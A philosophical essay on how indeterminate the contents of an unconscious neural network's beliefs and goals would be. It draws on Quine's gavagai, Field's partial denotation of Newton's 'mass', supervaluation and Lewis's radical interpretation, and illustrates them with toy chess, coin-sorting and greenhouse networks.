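# How indeterminate the content of an unconscious network would be: partial reference and supervaluation as models

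## What it is for a thought to have no single definite content

A walker who looks across a field and thinks that a rabbit is near has a thought about a rabbit. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, and they call what a mental state represents its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) uses the terms this way. The content of the walker's thought is that a rabbit is near. A word, or the part of a thought that corresponds to it, has reference. For example, "rabbit" refers to rabbits. A whole sentence or belief has truth conditions, the circumstances in which it would be true. The walker's belief is true if a rabbit is near and false if there is only a stone. We can know these conditions without knowing whether the belief is true.

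Two sentences can both be true and still differ in their truth conditions. "Snow is white" and "grass is green" are both true, but if soot blackened all snow, only the first would become false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* uses this pair to show how a theory of meaning might match true sentences with true sentences and still get the meanings wrong.

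The same content can also occur in different attitudes. A person can believe that it is hot outside, or want it to be. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that this difference matters a lot in an AI system, since a system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal. He also proposes a looser notion of belief and goal that does not require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70. The looser notion lets us ask about the contents of an unconscious network, meaning a neural network that we stipulate to have no experience. The stipulation leaves open whether any existing system has experience.

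A theory of content is an account of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. According to Chalmers, many such theories appeal to information or to use. On an information-based theory, a neuron that fires when an edge of a certain slant is in view represents such edges because it carries information about them. Use-based theories appeal to what a state causes. If amplifying a pattern of activity makes a system talk about cats or seek them out, that is evidence that the pattern represents cats. Information-based theories work well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use-based theories handle abstract concepts better, but Chalmers notes that these theories often leave many indeterminacies in content.

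### No answer, or an answer that nobody knows

Nobody knows how many rabbits were in a certain field at noon on a certain day in 1700, and probably nobody ever will, but there was some number of them. A question about a thought's content, by contrast, may have no definite answer to know.

A. W. Moore distinguishes underdetermination from indeterminacy in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*. Two accounts of something may contradict each other even though every possible piece of evidence fits both. If some fact makes one true and the other false, the choice between them is underdetermined by the evidence, and we don't know which is true. If there is no such fact, the choice is indeterminate. The philosopher W. V. Quine, who drew this distinction, held that the choice between rival theories in natural science is underdetermined, while the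 choice between rival accounts of what a language's words refer to is indeterminate.

Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had no right to treat translation and physics differently. Physics also has rival theories that fit all the data, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine replied that even if we choose one total theory of nature, and so fix every physical fact, two translators who accept that theory can still translate a foreigner's words in incompatible ways. Quine held that the physical facts are all the facts there are, so no fact could make one of these translations right and the other wrong.

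The strength of the reply depends on whether it is right about which facts count. Quine counted the speaker's dispositions to assent and dissent. Moore suggests considering other facts, such as those about the speaker's nervous system or the causal links between a word and the things it stands for. Someone who thinks that these facts, or others, pick out one interpretation will agree that behaviour doesn't settle which interpretation is correct, but deny that the matter is indeterminate.

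### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

Most of this literature starts from an example in Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is learning an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and in further trials speakers assent to "Gavagai?" whenever a rabbit is in view and dissent when none is. These trials can't distinguish the obvious translation, "rabbit", from "undetached rabbit part" or "rabbit stage". An undetached part is, for example, an ear still on the rabbit, and a stage is a brief slice of the rabbit's history. Both are present whenever a rabbit is, so a speaker whose word referred to either would assent on the same occasions. Pointing does not help, because a finger aimed at a rabbit is also aimed at a part and a stage of it. The linguist might point to the ear and then the foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but the question requires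 a translation of "the same as". If the phrase used means "is part of the same rabbit as", a yes is compatible with "gavagai" referring to parts.

For a long time, philosophers were vague about how closely the rival interpretations match. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, wrote out the semantic rules for a fragment of English on each interpretation and then looked for sentences that came out wrong. The stage interpretation held up well, although one worry was that a hutch with one rabbit in it all Tuesday would contain infinitely many rabbit stages and so, absurdly, infinitely many "rabbits". Counting stages of the same animal as one avoids this. The part interpretation did worse because, as Jerry Fodor objected, any part of a rabbit's ear is both a part of an ear and a part of a rabbit, which threatens to make "something is both a rabbit and an ear" true. One repair is to let context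 decide whether the ear or the whole animal is the relevant whole, but then nothing obvious stops the context from shifting mid-sentence. Williams concludes that stages and whole, lasting rabbits yield the same pattern of assent in all but obscure contexts, while parts give odd results in fairly ordinary ones. So the case for indeterminacy between rabbits and stages is much stronger than the case for indeterminacy between rabbits and parts.

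### Where experience comes in

Most people will object that they know they think about rabbits. Several critics of Quine, including John Searle, take this as a reason to reject his conclusion, which would apply to one's own words as much as to a foreigner's. Other philosophers accept Quine's point about the physical facts but add experience to them. On the phenomenal intentionality theory, conscious experience is the source of some content, and all other content derives at least partly from that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the theory's appeal with a Martian who knows every physical fact about the Earth but still cannot tell whether its inhabitants think of rabbits or of undetached rabbit parts. According to the argument, the inhabitants can tell because thinking of rabbits feels different from thinking of undetached rabbit parts. George Graham, Terence Horgan and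 John Tienson hold that without experience there is no "one, determinate, right answer" about a state's content, in a passage that Pautz quotes and criticises in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*

If Graham, Horgan and Tienson are right, an unconscious network lacks the experience that gives a human thought a single content. It still has its weights, activations, training history and causal links to the world, but by hypothesis these do not single out one content. Most versions of the theory allow unconscious states to have content, but a person's unconscious belief usually gets it from that person's conscious states, and the network has none. Their passage concerns human thought, so this argument applies their idea to a new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the theory as a claim about all actual states that have content, and leaves room for merely possible ones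 that owe nothing to consciousness. A conclusion about every conceivable unconscious network would therefore need a stronger premise.

### The admissible set

An assignment of contents to an unconscious network's states is a candidate if it fits every fact that bears on content, whatever those facts turn out to be. All the candidates together form the network's admissible set. If the set has one member, the network has a definite content. If it has several, no fact makes one more correct than another, and the network is related to them somewhat as a word is related to its referents in Hartry Field's account of partial denotation. On that account, a word can partly refer to each of several things without determinately referring to any of them.

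We learn little from the fact that a thought has several candidate contents until we know how much they differ. Williams contrasts two cases with the word "London". It would be unsurprising if the word were indeterminate between areas of land and housing with slightly different boundaries. But some philosophers have argued that it is indeterminate between all objects, including the star Betelgeuse.

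Two candidate interpretations of a network are nearly equivalent when they give the same answers to the questions we ordinarily ask about it. Chalmers gives a short record of what a chess program might be thinking: its goal is to win the game, it judges with a confidence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and so it makes the move. If we reinterpret the record in Quine's manner, so that every mention of the queen refers to a present stage of the queen, the answer to "Is it trying to win?" stays the same.

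A second reinterpretation would make the content much less definite. Suppose the program's goal is to lose, and it judges with a confidence of 0.8 that the queen move will lose. It makes the same move. Chalmers cites a familiar principle that, roughly, a system desires something when it acts in a way that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. On this one move, both interpretations satisfy the principle. If both also fit every other fact that bears on content, the admissible set would be wildly open, meaning that its members would disagree on ordinary questions about what the system believes or wants. Few people would expect the losing interpretation to fit an ordinary chess program, whose training rewarded wins. But theories of content differ on whether training can rule out that interpretation in a system without experience.

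This raises the questions of how much the members of an unconscious network's admissible set would differ, and how much they can differ while a goal attribution still holds. A goal attribution is a claim that the system wants, aims at or is trying to bring about some particular thing.

### Three ways for candidates to agree

Candidates can give whole thoughts the same truth conditions. They can also agree about the actual environment, so that any thought true there on one candidate is true on the others. Or they can predict the same behaviour.

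Candidate interpretations can differ widely in what they assign to single words and still agree on when whole thoughts are true. Donald Davidson imagined an interpretation on which "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, which is open sea, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as before. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson thought such differences were as harmless as the difference between Fahrenheit and centigrade, provided that an interpreter picks one scheme and keeps to it.

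We can adapt a pair of terms from Quine to show that the three kinds of agreement don't always occur together. An old American five-cent coin had an Indian's head on the front and a buffalo on the back, so "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" applied to the same coins. Imagine a network that sorts coins with a camera that sees only their fronts, and that drops every coin with the head on it into a tray. On one candidate interpretation, it believes that each such coin bears the head, and its goal is to collect coins with heads. On the other, it believes that each has a buffalo on the hidden side, and its goal is to collect coins with buffaloes. As long as all the coins are normal, each belief is true whenever the other is. The predicted behaviour is also the same for any coin, because the network sees only the front. The truth conditions still differ, because a forged coin with the head on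 the front and an eagle on the back would make the first belief true and the second false.

If one such forgery enters the actual supply, the two candidates no longer apply to the same things in the actual environment. The network is correct on the first candidate and mistaken on the second, but it drops the coin into the tray either way. Davidson's case of a speaker who calls emeralds "blue" has the same structure. We can take the speaker to mean green and be right, or to mean blue and be wrong, and nothing in the speaker's behaviour decides between these interpretations.

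If we remove the forgery and add a second camera that sees the backs, the two candidates again apply to the same actual coins, because every coin in the supply is normal. But they predict different behaviour. A collector of heads would keep an eagle-backed coin, and a collector of buffaloes would throw it out. This difference can matter even if nobody ever mints such a coin. Quine held that what a speaker would say of such a forgery already makes a difference to the meaning of the speaker's words, "whether we know it or not". If a network's dispositions likewise bear on content, one of the two candidates was never admissible.

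Candidate interpretations that agree on truth conditions also agree about the actual environment, because truth conditions cover actual circumstances as well as possible ones. They agree about behaviour only if they also agree about which states are beliefs and which are goals. For example, one state of the sorting network might have the content that the tray is full. We would expect the network to stop if that state is a belief, and to go on sorting if it is a goal.

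## Field's account of words that partly refer to several things

Since Einstein, physicists have distinguished two quantities that Isaac Newton's word "mass" might have referred to. A body's rest mass, also called its proper mass, is the same at any speed. Its relativistic mass, which is its momentum divided by its velocity, increases with speed. Newton did not know of this distinction. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field concluded that no fact settles which of the two quantities Newton was referring to.

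By then Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend had persuaded many philosophers that when a scientific theory changes, the meanings of its words change too, which made it hard to see how anyone could rationally compare the old theory with the new. Field's account allows some comparison, because a sentence can be plainly true or false even when a word in it has no definite referent.

### Why "mass" is neither definite nor empty

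Ryan (2002), in *Feyerabend and incommensurability*, traces Field's argument to Newton's beliefs that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity and that its mass does not change with its motion. The first belief is true if "mass" refers to relativistic mass and false if it refers to rest mass, while the reverse holds for the second. Both beliefs were central to Newton's physics, so Field saw no basis for choosing between the two interpretations.

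Field held that Newton's word "mass" partially denoted both rest mass and relativistic mass and fully denoted neither. Although no quantity fits both beliefs, he did not conclude that the word referred to nothing, because then no measurement of mass before Einstein would have been true. Suppose a Newtonian carefully weighs an object on a pan balance and reports that its mass is between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms. We want to count this report as true, and it is true of both the object's rest mass and its relativistic mass.

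Every time Newton used "mass", the word partially denoted both quantities. This differs from ordinary ambiguity. A speaker who says "bank" on a given occasion usually means either the side of a river or a place that holds money.

Field then defined truth for sentences with such words. A structure assigns one definite referent to each term in a sentence and a definite range of application to each predicate. It fits the sentence if it assigns to each word only something that the word partially denotes. The sentence is true if it is true in every structure that fits it, and false if it is false in every one. If it is true in some and false in others, its truth value is indeterminate. When each word denotes only one thing, only one structure fits, and the definition gives the ordinary result.

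Suppose a body with a rest mass of 1 kg moves at 0.6 times the speed of light. Its relativistic mass is its rest mass divided by the square root of 1 − v²/c², where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. The square root is 0.8, so the relativistic mass is 1.25 kg.

| Newtonian sentence about the body | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its mass is 1 kg | true | false | indeterminate |
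| Its mass is under 2 kg | true | true | true |
| Its mass is over 2 kg | false | false | false |
| Its momentum is its mass times its velocity | false | true | indeterminate |
| Its mass is the same as when it was at rest | true | false | indeterminate |
| Its momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass is the same as when it was at rest | false | false | false |

The last sentence joins two indeterminate claims, yet it is plainly false, because no single choice of referent makes both halves true.

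### Candidates that agree at one speed and not at another

The Earth travels round the sun at about 30 km/s, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed, rest mass and relativistic mass differ by about five parts in a billion, or five micrograms in a kilogram, so almost any question Newton could have tested has the same answer for both. At 0.6 of the speed of light, relativistic mass is a quarter greater than rest mass. Above about 87 per cent of the speed of light, the relativistic mass of our 1 kg body passes 2 kg, and even "its mass is under 2 kg" becomes indeterminate.

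Whether two candidates are nearly equivalent or far apart can therefore depend on the conditions. Field was writing about words in scientific theories, but the point also applies to an unconscious network. For example, a network that waters a greenhouse might have two candidate goals, healthy plants and green leaves. In an ordinary season, the healthy plants are the green ones, so nearly every question about what the network is trying to do has the same answer under both candidates. That changes if a healthy variety with red leaves is added. If the network waters the new plants on some days and neglects them on others, with no pattern that favours either goal, then part of its behaviour fits one candidate and part fits the other, as with Newton's pair of beliefs at high speed, and we can no longer treat the difference between the candidates as harmless.

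Indeterminacy can also arise without a false theory. Ryan discusses a case from the philosopher Michael Devitt, in which the owner of a cat called Nana mistakenly points at Jemima, the neighbour's black cat, and tells a friend "This is Nana". The friend had already heard of Nana, so the friend's later uses of the name have causal links to both cats. "Nana is a cat" is true of both, and "Nana is a Persian" is false of both. "Nana is black" is true only of Jemima, and Devitt counts it as partly true. An internal state of a network could likewise get its role from two kinds of thing in the training data. On a theory that ties content to causal history, the state might then partially denote both.

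### Is Newton's word really a case of this?

Field also thought that many of our current scientific terms are indeterminate. David Papineau objected in 1979 that this undermines the account: if even "rest mass" and "relativistic mass" have no definite referents, we have no reason to expect any of Newton's sentences to be determinately true. Ryan agrees. But Field's definition doesn't require the candidate referents to be perfectly precise. Suppose future physicists split rest mass into two quantities that differ in the tenth decimal place. The report from the pan balance would still be true of both. Papineau's objection shows that we can't be certain which sentences are safe from later discoveries. It would show that none are safe only if later distinctions made a large difference even to ordinary measurements.

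*Theory-Dependent Terms* (Papineau 1996) helps to explain which words are at risk of indeterminate reference. Papineau argues that nothing settles exactly which parts of a theory define its terms, but that this usually does no harm. For example, we might define atoms as the smallest parts of matter that chemical means can separate, with a different kind for each element, and add that they combine in simple whole-number ratios. The same things fit the definition whether the ratios are part of it or a discovery about atoms, so the reference of "atom" is unaffected. "Mass" is different, because Newton's two beliefs about it fit different quantities. When an imprecise definition does leave a term's reference indeterminate, Papineau recommends tightening the definition.

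Philip Kitcher instead let different uses of a word refer to different things. The chemist Joseph Priestley believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and he used "dephlogisticated air" for air without it. On Kitcher's account, Priestley sometimes referred to oxygen, which he had produced in his laboratory, and sometimes to nothing, depending on what prompted the remark. In 1978, Kitcher could find no convincing historical case that called for partial reference, although Ryan notes that Kitcher and Kyle Stanford later found one. If a network's state has one content in some settings and another elsewhere, Kitcher's approach fits it better than Field's, and the state has a definite content in each setting.

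John Earman and Arthur Fine went further in *Against Indeterminacy* (1977), arguing that Newton simply referred to rest mass. According to Ryan, they also held that "mass" in modern physics refers only to rest mass, though they did not rule out partial reference. Their objection therefore challenges Field's example but not his definition of truth. Modern usage alone can't settle what a seventeenth-century word referred to, but the case for rest mass is stronger than Field's two beliefs suggest.

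Newton assumed that all clocks keep the same time, so he had no reason to distinguish the distance a body covers per second on our clock from the distance it covers per second on a clock it carries. In our example, the carried clock runs at 0.8 of the rate of ours, so the distance per second on that clock is 0.75 of the distance light covers in a second on ours. If we multiply this by the rest mass of 1 kg, we get the body's correct momentum. So if "velocity" refers to distance per second on the carried clock, both of Newton's beliefs are true of rest mass. But some of his other beliefs are then false, because we can no longer divide the width of a room by the body's "velocity" to get the time it takes to cross by the clock on the wall. Whether "mass" is indeterminate thus depends partly on how we interpret the words around it.

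### Choices that must be made together

Field discussed Quine's "rabbit" example in *Quine and the Correspondence Theory* (1974). Williams places the paper in a tradition that treats Quine's problem as one about reference rather than translation. On this approach, "rabbit" partially refers to rabbits and partially to alternatives such as rabbit stages, but we can't choose its referent without also choosing one for "same".

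Suppose we watch one rabbit from noon until one o'clock and then say, "This is the same rabbit as the one we saw at noon." If "rabbit" refers to whole, lasting rabbits and "same" refers to identity, the sentence is true. It is also true if "rabbit" refers to stages and "same" refers to the relation between two stages of one animal. But if "rabbit" refers to stages and "same" still refers to identity, the sentence is false, because the stage at noon is not the stage at one o'clock. If every combination were admissible, this ordinary true sentence would be indeterminate. No speaker's usage supports combining stages with identity, so we should exclude that combination. The choices for the two words are therefore linked, and Field calls this kind of indeterminacy holistic.

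Robert Brandom's example, which Field uses in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000), shows the same thing with less room for dispute. The number −1 has two square roots, which we call i and −i. Imagine a community of English speakers, cut off from everyone else, who discover these numbers and call them / and \. The numbers 1 and −1 are easy to tell apart, since 1 is its own square and −1 is not. But replacing i with −i throughout a mathematical sentence never changes its truth value, so nothing in the community's mathematics could favour translating / as i over translating it as −i. Field concludes that there is no fact about which of their symbols refers to our i.

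With two symbols and two roots, there are four possible assignments. The speakers hold that / and \ are different numbers, which excludes the two assignments that give both symbols the same root. On each of the remaining two, "/ squared is −1" and "/ is not \" are both true. Only sentences such as "/ is i", which mix the two vocabularies, lack a determinate truth value. Nothing favours one root over the other, but this indeterminacy does not affect the community's own mathematics.

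Other linked choices are harder to carry through. Gareth Evans, whom Williams discusses, asked what "white" would apply to if "rabbit" referred to undetached rabbit parts. If it applies to all and only white things, a brown rabbit with a white foot counts as a "white rabbit", because the foot is both white and a rabbit part. If it applies only to parts of white rabbits, "white house" applies to nothing. If it applies to any part of a white thing, the brown rabbit again counts as a "white rabbit", because its foot is a white thing and every part of the foot is a rabbit part. A strange interpretation of one word therefore requires changes to the interpretation of other words, and if no such changes work, the strange interpretation is not a candidate.

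When we apply this to an unconscious network, a candidate has to assign contents to all of the network's states together. The losing interpretation of the chess program, for example, had to change both the goal and the judgement. So there may be far fewer admissible interpretations than we would get by multiplying together the number of options for each state.

### Indeterminacy in our own words

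We can easily accept that Newton's words were indeterminate, since we now know what he was missing. Field (2000) argues that our own words are probably no more determinate. Before Newton, people said that one thing was "heavier than" another without distinguishing mass from weight. Suppose a 3 kg object is on the moon and a 1 kg object is on the Earth. The object on the moon has more mass but weighs only about half as much, since the moon's gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's. In the old sense of "heavier than", there is no fact about which is heavier. If the object on the moon had a mass of 12 kg, it would have both more mass and more weight, so it would determinately be heavier.

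Newton in effect discovered that "heavier than" was indeterminate, and Einstein then discovered the same about "more massive than". Field sees no reason to think such discoveries have ended. He mentions the Ricci tensor, a quantity in Einstein's theory of gravitation that physicists expect will need replacing at very small scales. The term "Ricci tensor" is unlikely to refer straightforwardly, but also unlikely to refer to nothing.

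Field has to explain how "i" can lack a definite referent when it seems beyond question that our word "i" refers to i and to nothing else. His answer is that "refers" is also indeterminate, and that its interpretation is linked to that of "i". If we call the two roots A and B, every candidate that assigns A to "i" also interprets "refers" so that it relates "i" to A alone, and every candidate that assigns B interprets "refers" to match. The sentence "'i' refers to i" is therefore true on all of them. "'/' refers to i" is not true on all of them, because we learned to use "refers" with our own words and never linked it in this way to the foreign symbol. Our "i" is just as indeterminate as their "/", but we don't notice because "refers" is indeterminate in a matching way.

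If Field is right, our word "rabbit" would refer to rabbits whether or not the word were indeterminate, so insisting that it does proves little. A philosopher who thinks that experience settles what the word refers to has to point to something else, such as how it feels to think of a rabbit. The same applies if an unconscious network produces the English sentence "My word 'rabbit' refers to rabbits." If its words "refers" and "rabbit" are linked as ours are, the sentence is true on every candidate, so its truth is no evidence that the network has a single definite content.

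Stephen Leeds accepts that words in earlier theories can be indeterminate but denies that indeterminacy makes sense for our own words. Field takes Leeds to hold that our notion of reference, as applied to our own words, comes only from sentences like "'i' refers to i". On this view, we can ask only how best to translate other people's words into ours, and sometimes no single translation is best. Nimtz (2005) agrees that it is hard to see how reference could be indeterminate if it consisted only in such trivial sentences, but thinks this view avoids the problem rather than solving it.

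Field admits that his account of "refers" does not answer Leeds. It explains how indeterminacy in "i" would spread to "refers", but Leeds wants to know what indeterminacy in "i" could be. Field notes that it would be circular to answer that a word is indeterminate when several admissible interpretations disagree about it, because we seem to have to define an admissible interpretation as one that is either correct or such that no fact settles whether it is correct, and this definition uses the idea we wanted to explain. Defining a network's candidates as the assignments that fit every fact bearing on content avoids this circularity only if we can say which facts those are without relying on the notion of indeterminacy.

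Field's reply therefore starts from degrees of belief, which measure how confident a person is in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody knows whether the number of rabbits in a particular field in 1700 was odd or even, but our confidence in the two answers should add up to 1. Field proposes that when we regard a claim as indeterminate, our confidence in it and in its denial should add up to less than 1. Suppose we give probabilities of 0.2 to Sam's being determinately rich, 0.3 to his being determinately not rich and 0.5 to his being a borderline case. Then we should believe "Sam is rich" to degree 0.2 and "Sam is not rich" to degree 0.3. We should still be certain that he is either rich or not.

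If we add the symbols / and \ to our language, we can be certain that i is one or the other, but our confidence in each of the claims "/ is i" and "\ is i" should be 0. This describes the indeterminacy of "i" without any theory of reference, so even someone who shares Leeds's view of reference can accept it. Leeds could answer that indeterminate words belong to a second-class part of our language, and that we merely lack a unique translation of them into the first-class part. Field replies that we could say in the first-class part that −1 has two square roots without naming either, and "i" would then still have two equally good translations.

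A possible objection is that Field explains only what it is to treat a claim as indeterminate, not what it is for a claim to be indeterminate. Field replies by comparing indeterminacy to objective chance, which philosophers also struggle to define in other terms. He argues that we understand chance largely through its effect on how confident we should be, and that we can understand indeterminacy in the same way.

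Leeds's objection matters less for an unconscious network than for our own language. The network's states are not our words, so even on his view there may be no best translation of them into our terms. Field's proposal has a practical consequence for anyone interpreting such a network. Someone who thinks the greenhouse network has a definite but hidden goal might give healthy plants and green leaves a probability of 0.5 each, and look for evidence to decide between them. On Field's proposal, someone sure that the goal is indeterminate between the two should be certain that it is one or the other, have no confidence in either answer, and stop looking for such evidence.

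## Applying supervaluation to beliefs and goals

An "or" sentence is normally true because at least one of its parts is true. Supervaluation is a way of assigning truth values that drops this requirement but keeps the laws of ordinary logic. It therefore allows us to be certain that the greenhouse network wants healthy plants or green leaves while having no confidence in either answer, though this may seem odd.

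Van Fraassen (1966), in *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic*, developed supervaluation for sentences with names that refer to nothing. He found no plausible reason to call "Pegasus has a white hind leg" either true or false. His method considers every way of filling this gap. One valuation makes the sentence true, another makes it false, and each assigns truth values to longer sentences by the usual rules. A supervaluation then makes a sentence true if all these valuations make it true, false if they all make it false, and otherwise leaves it without a truth value. So neither "Pegasus has a white hind leg" nor its denial has a truth value, but "Either Pegasus has a white hind leg or he does not" is true, because every valuation makes one half of it true.

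*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine 1975) applies the method to vague words. Suppose a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" are both indeterminate. Yet "The blob is pink and red" is false, because the two colours exclude each other, and "The blob is pink or red" is true, because there is no third colour between them. We can't work out these results from the values of the parts alone. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" also has two indeterminate parts, but it is indeterminate rather than false, because it is equivalent to "The blob is pink".

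Fine's solution resembles Field's definition of truth for sentences about "mass". We consider every admissible way of making the words completely precise, and call a sentence supertrue if it is true on all of them and superfalse if it is false on all of them. Any other sentence is indeterminate. The choices for "pink" and "red" are linked, so wherever we draw the line between them, the blob is either pink or red. The choices for "pink" and "small" are not linked. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", it is both pink and small on some ways of drawing the lines but not on others, so "The blob is pink and small" is indeterminate.

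To apply supervaluation to a network, we use the candidates in place of the ways of making words precise. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, shows how to extend the method from vague words to cases where several interpretations of a language tie. A word then partially refers to something if it refers to it on some of the tied interpretations but not all. Williams's definitions concern words, but we can define similar terms for attitudes. A network determinately has a goal if every candidate assigns it that goal, determinately lacks the goal if none does, and partially has it if only some do.

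We can use supervaluation to work out what we may conclude from a set of admissible candidates, but not to determine which candidates are admissible or explain why a network has the ones it has. García-Carpintero, in *Supervaluationism and the Report of Vague Contents*, quotes a similar warning from Vann McGee that this kind of mathematics cannot explain anything about how people use language.

### Two ways of counting attitudes

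Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, imagined a man called Karl and asked how the facts about Karl as a physical system determine what he believes, wants and means. Lewis's answer is that Karl has the attitudes assigned to him by the scheme of interpretation that best fits certain constraints. If several schemes tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever those schemes disagree. Lewis thinks we can still speak of Karl's attitudes in two natural senses. We can count only the attitudes that all the tied schemes assign or, "more daringly", all those that any of them assigns.

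The greenhouse network shows the difference. Under the health candidate, it wants healthy plants and believes that water keeps them healthy. Under the leaf candidate, it wants green leaves and believes that water keeps them green. We assume that these are the only candidates and that each assigns just one goal. We can exclude mixed interpretations, because a network that wanted healthy plants and believed only that water keeps leaves green would have no reason to water anything.

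| Attribution | Health candidate | Leaf candidate | If all must agree | If one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wants healthy plants | true | false | indeterminate | holds |
| It wants green leaves | false | true | indeterminate | holds |
| It wants healthy plants or it wants green leaves | true | true | true | holds |
| It wants healthy plants and it wants green leaves | false | false | false | does not hold |
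| It believes that water will bring about what it wants | true | true | true | holds |
| It wants the plants to die | false | false | false | does not hold |

"It has a goal" is supertrue because the network has a goal on each candidate, even though the two candidates share no goal. A list of the attitudes on which the candidates agree would therefore include no goals, so it would not describe the network completely. We have to check whether the candidates agree on whole attributions, including those with "or" and "some", and not just look for attitudes they share.

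The more daring sense has a similar problem. If we give the network every attitude that any candidate assigns, it has two goals. Neither candidate describes a network like that, and a network with two goals would have to trade one off against the other when they conflicted. We avoid this by checking each attribution separately and counting it if at least one candidate makes it true, as in the last column. Each goal then counts, but we can't combine them to conclude that the network has both. Lewis compares this to deciding what is true in an inconsistent story. If the hero's scar is on his left arm in one chapter and on his right in another, we can accept each location separately without concluding that he has two scars.

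We can define either way of counting in terms of the other, because an attribution holds on all the candidates exactly when its denial holds on none. Fine suspected that a similar dispute, over whether vague sentences are neither true nor false, or both true and false, might be purely verbal. But the choice affects what people will take us to mean. If the chess program could be trying either to win or to lose, it has neither goal on the first way of counting and both on the second. The gap grows as we add conflicting candidates, and a very wide admissible set would leave us with almost no goals to attribute on the first way and far too many on the second.

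Lewis mentions another source of indeterminacy, his view that the best scheme is the one that does best for a whole kind of system. In his example, a certain hardware state in a mass-produced calculator is the state of having a particular number in register 17. In a defective calculator, that state may not play its usual role, but we would still say that the number is in register 17, because that is what the state is in calculators of that model. Indeterminacy arises because it may be unclear which kind of system matters.

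A network's goal could easily be indeterminate because the network belongs to more than one kind. Suppose a company installs copies of one network in a hundred greenhouses, and each copy goes on learning from its own plants. We might take a copy's kind to be all hundred copies, or only those that have learned from red-leaved plants. If the best scheme for the wider kind assigns the leaf candidate, the best scheme for the narrower kind assigns the health candidate, and nothing makes either kind the right one, then the copy's goal is indeterminate even though each kind has a single best scheme.

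### "Or" outside a belief and "or" inside it

Suppose the network has an internal state that, on the health candidate, is the belief that plant 7 is healthy. On the leaf candidate, the same state is the belief that plant 7 has green leaves. It is then supertrue that either the network believes that plant 7 is healthy or it believes that plant 7 has green leaves, but it is indeterminate which. The "or" joins two claims about the network, so this is different from saying "The network believes that plant 7 is healthy or has green leaves", where the "or" is part of what the network believes.

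We can see the difference by asking when each belief would be true.

| Plant 7 | Belief indeterminate between "healthy" and "green-leaved" | Belief that it is healthy or green-leaved |
|---|---|---|
| healthy, green leaves | true | true |
| healthy, red leaves | indeterminate | true |
| sick, green leaves | indeterminate | true |
| sick, brown leaves | false | false |

The belief in the last column is less specific than a belief that the plant is healthy, but its truth conditions are just as definite. Fine illustrates the difference between a general meaning and an incomplete one by stipulating meanings for "nice" as applied to numbers. If we stipulate only that a number is nice if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13, nothing settles whether 14 is nice, because the word's meaning is incomplete. Suppose we stipulate instead that a number is nice if and only if it is greater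 than 15. The word is then very general, since it applies to infinitely many numbers, but its meaning is complete and 14 is not nice.

We can still infer the "or" belief from the "or" attribution if anyone who believes something also believes every "or" claim that follows from it. Some theories of belief accept this principle. On those theories, the network believes on both candidates that plant 7 is healthy or has green leaves, although on each it also has a more specific belief. Without the principle, the inference fails, because each candidate may assign the network a single belief about plant 7 that contains no "or". The principle is implausible for goals, since someone who wants a letter posted need not want it to be posted or burnt.

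The "or" interpretation may itself be a candidate. If it fits all the facts as well as the other two, then on one admissible candidate the network believes only that plant 7 is healthy or has green leaves. On that candidate, it believes neither that the plant is healthy nor that it has green leaves, so our original attribution is no longer supertrue.

The "or" content is therefore a rival interpretation that needs its own evidence, not a harmless summary of the indeterminacy, and sometimes the evidence will be against it. For example, the network might sometimes treat sick plants whose leaves are still green, and sometimes try to turn the leaves of healthy red plants green. The health candidate explains the first behaviour and the leaf candidate explains the second. A goal of having plants that are healthy or green explains neither, because in both cases the plant already meets it.

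### Reporting an indeterminate state in our own words

Stephen Schiffer has argued that supervaluation goes wrong when we report what someone says or thinks. In his example, which García-Carpintero discusses, Al points to a place and tells Bob, "Ben was there." Later, Bob points in the same direction and reports, "Al said that Ben was there." Al's "there" has no exact boundary, so according to supervaluation it refers indeterminately to a huge number of precise regions. His statement is true if Ben was in all of them. Bob's "there" refers indeterminately to the same regions, so his report seems to be true only if Al said of each region that Ben was in it. But Al said nothing about any precise region, so Bob's report would be false, although it is obviously true.

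Schiffer thinks one could reply that a clause with a vague predicate such as "bald" refers to a single vague proposition and not to many precise ones, but that this reply would not work for the "there" in "that Ben was there". Bob's report implies that there is a place where Al said Ben was, so his "there" has to refer to a place. It can't refer to the whole set of precise regions, because a set of places is not a place.

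García-Carpintero's first reply, in *Vagueness and Indirect Discourse* (2000), is that Bob's "there" both refers indeterminately to a precise region and indicates that Al's thought was imprecise. The reference lets us infer that there is a place where Al said Ben was. We can represent the imprecision by the set of regions that Al's thought fails to distinguish. We can't replace "there" with exact coordinates, because that would make Al's thought look more precise than it was.

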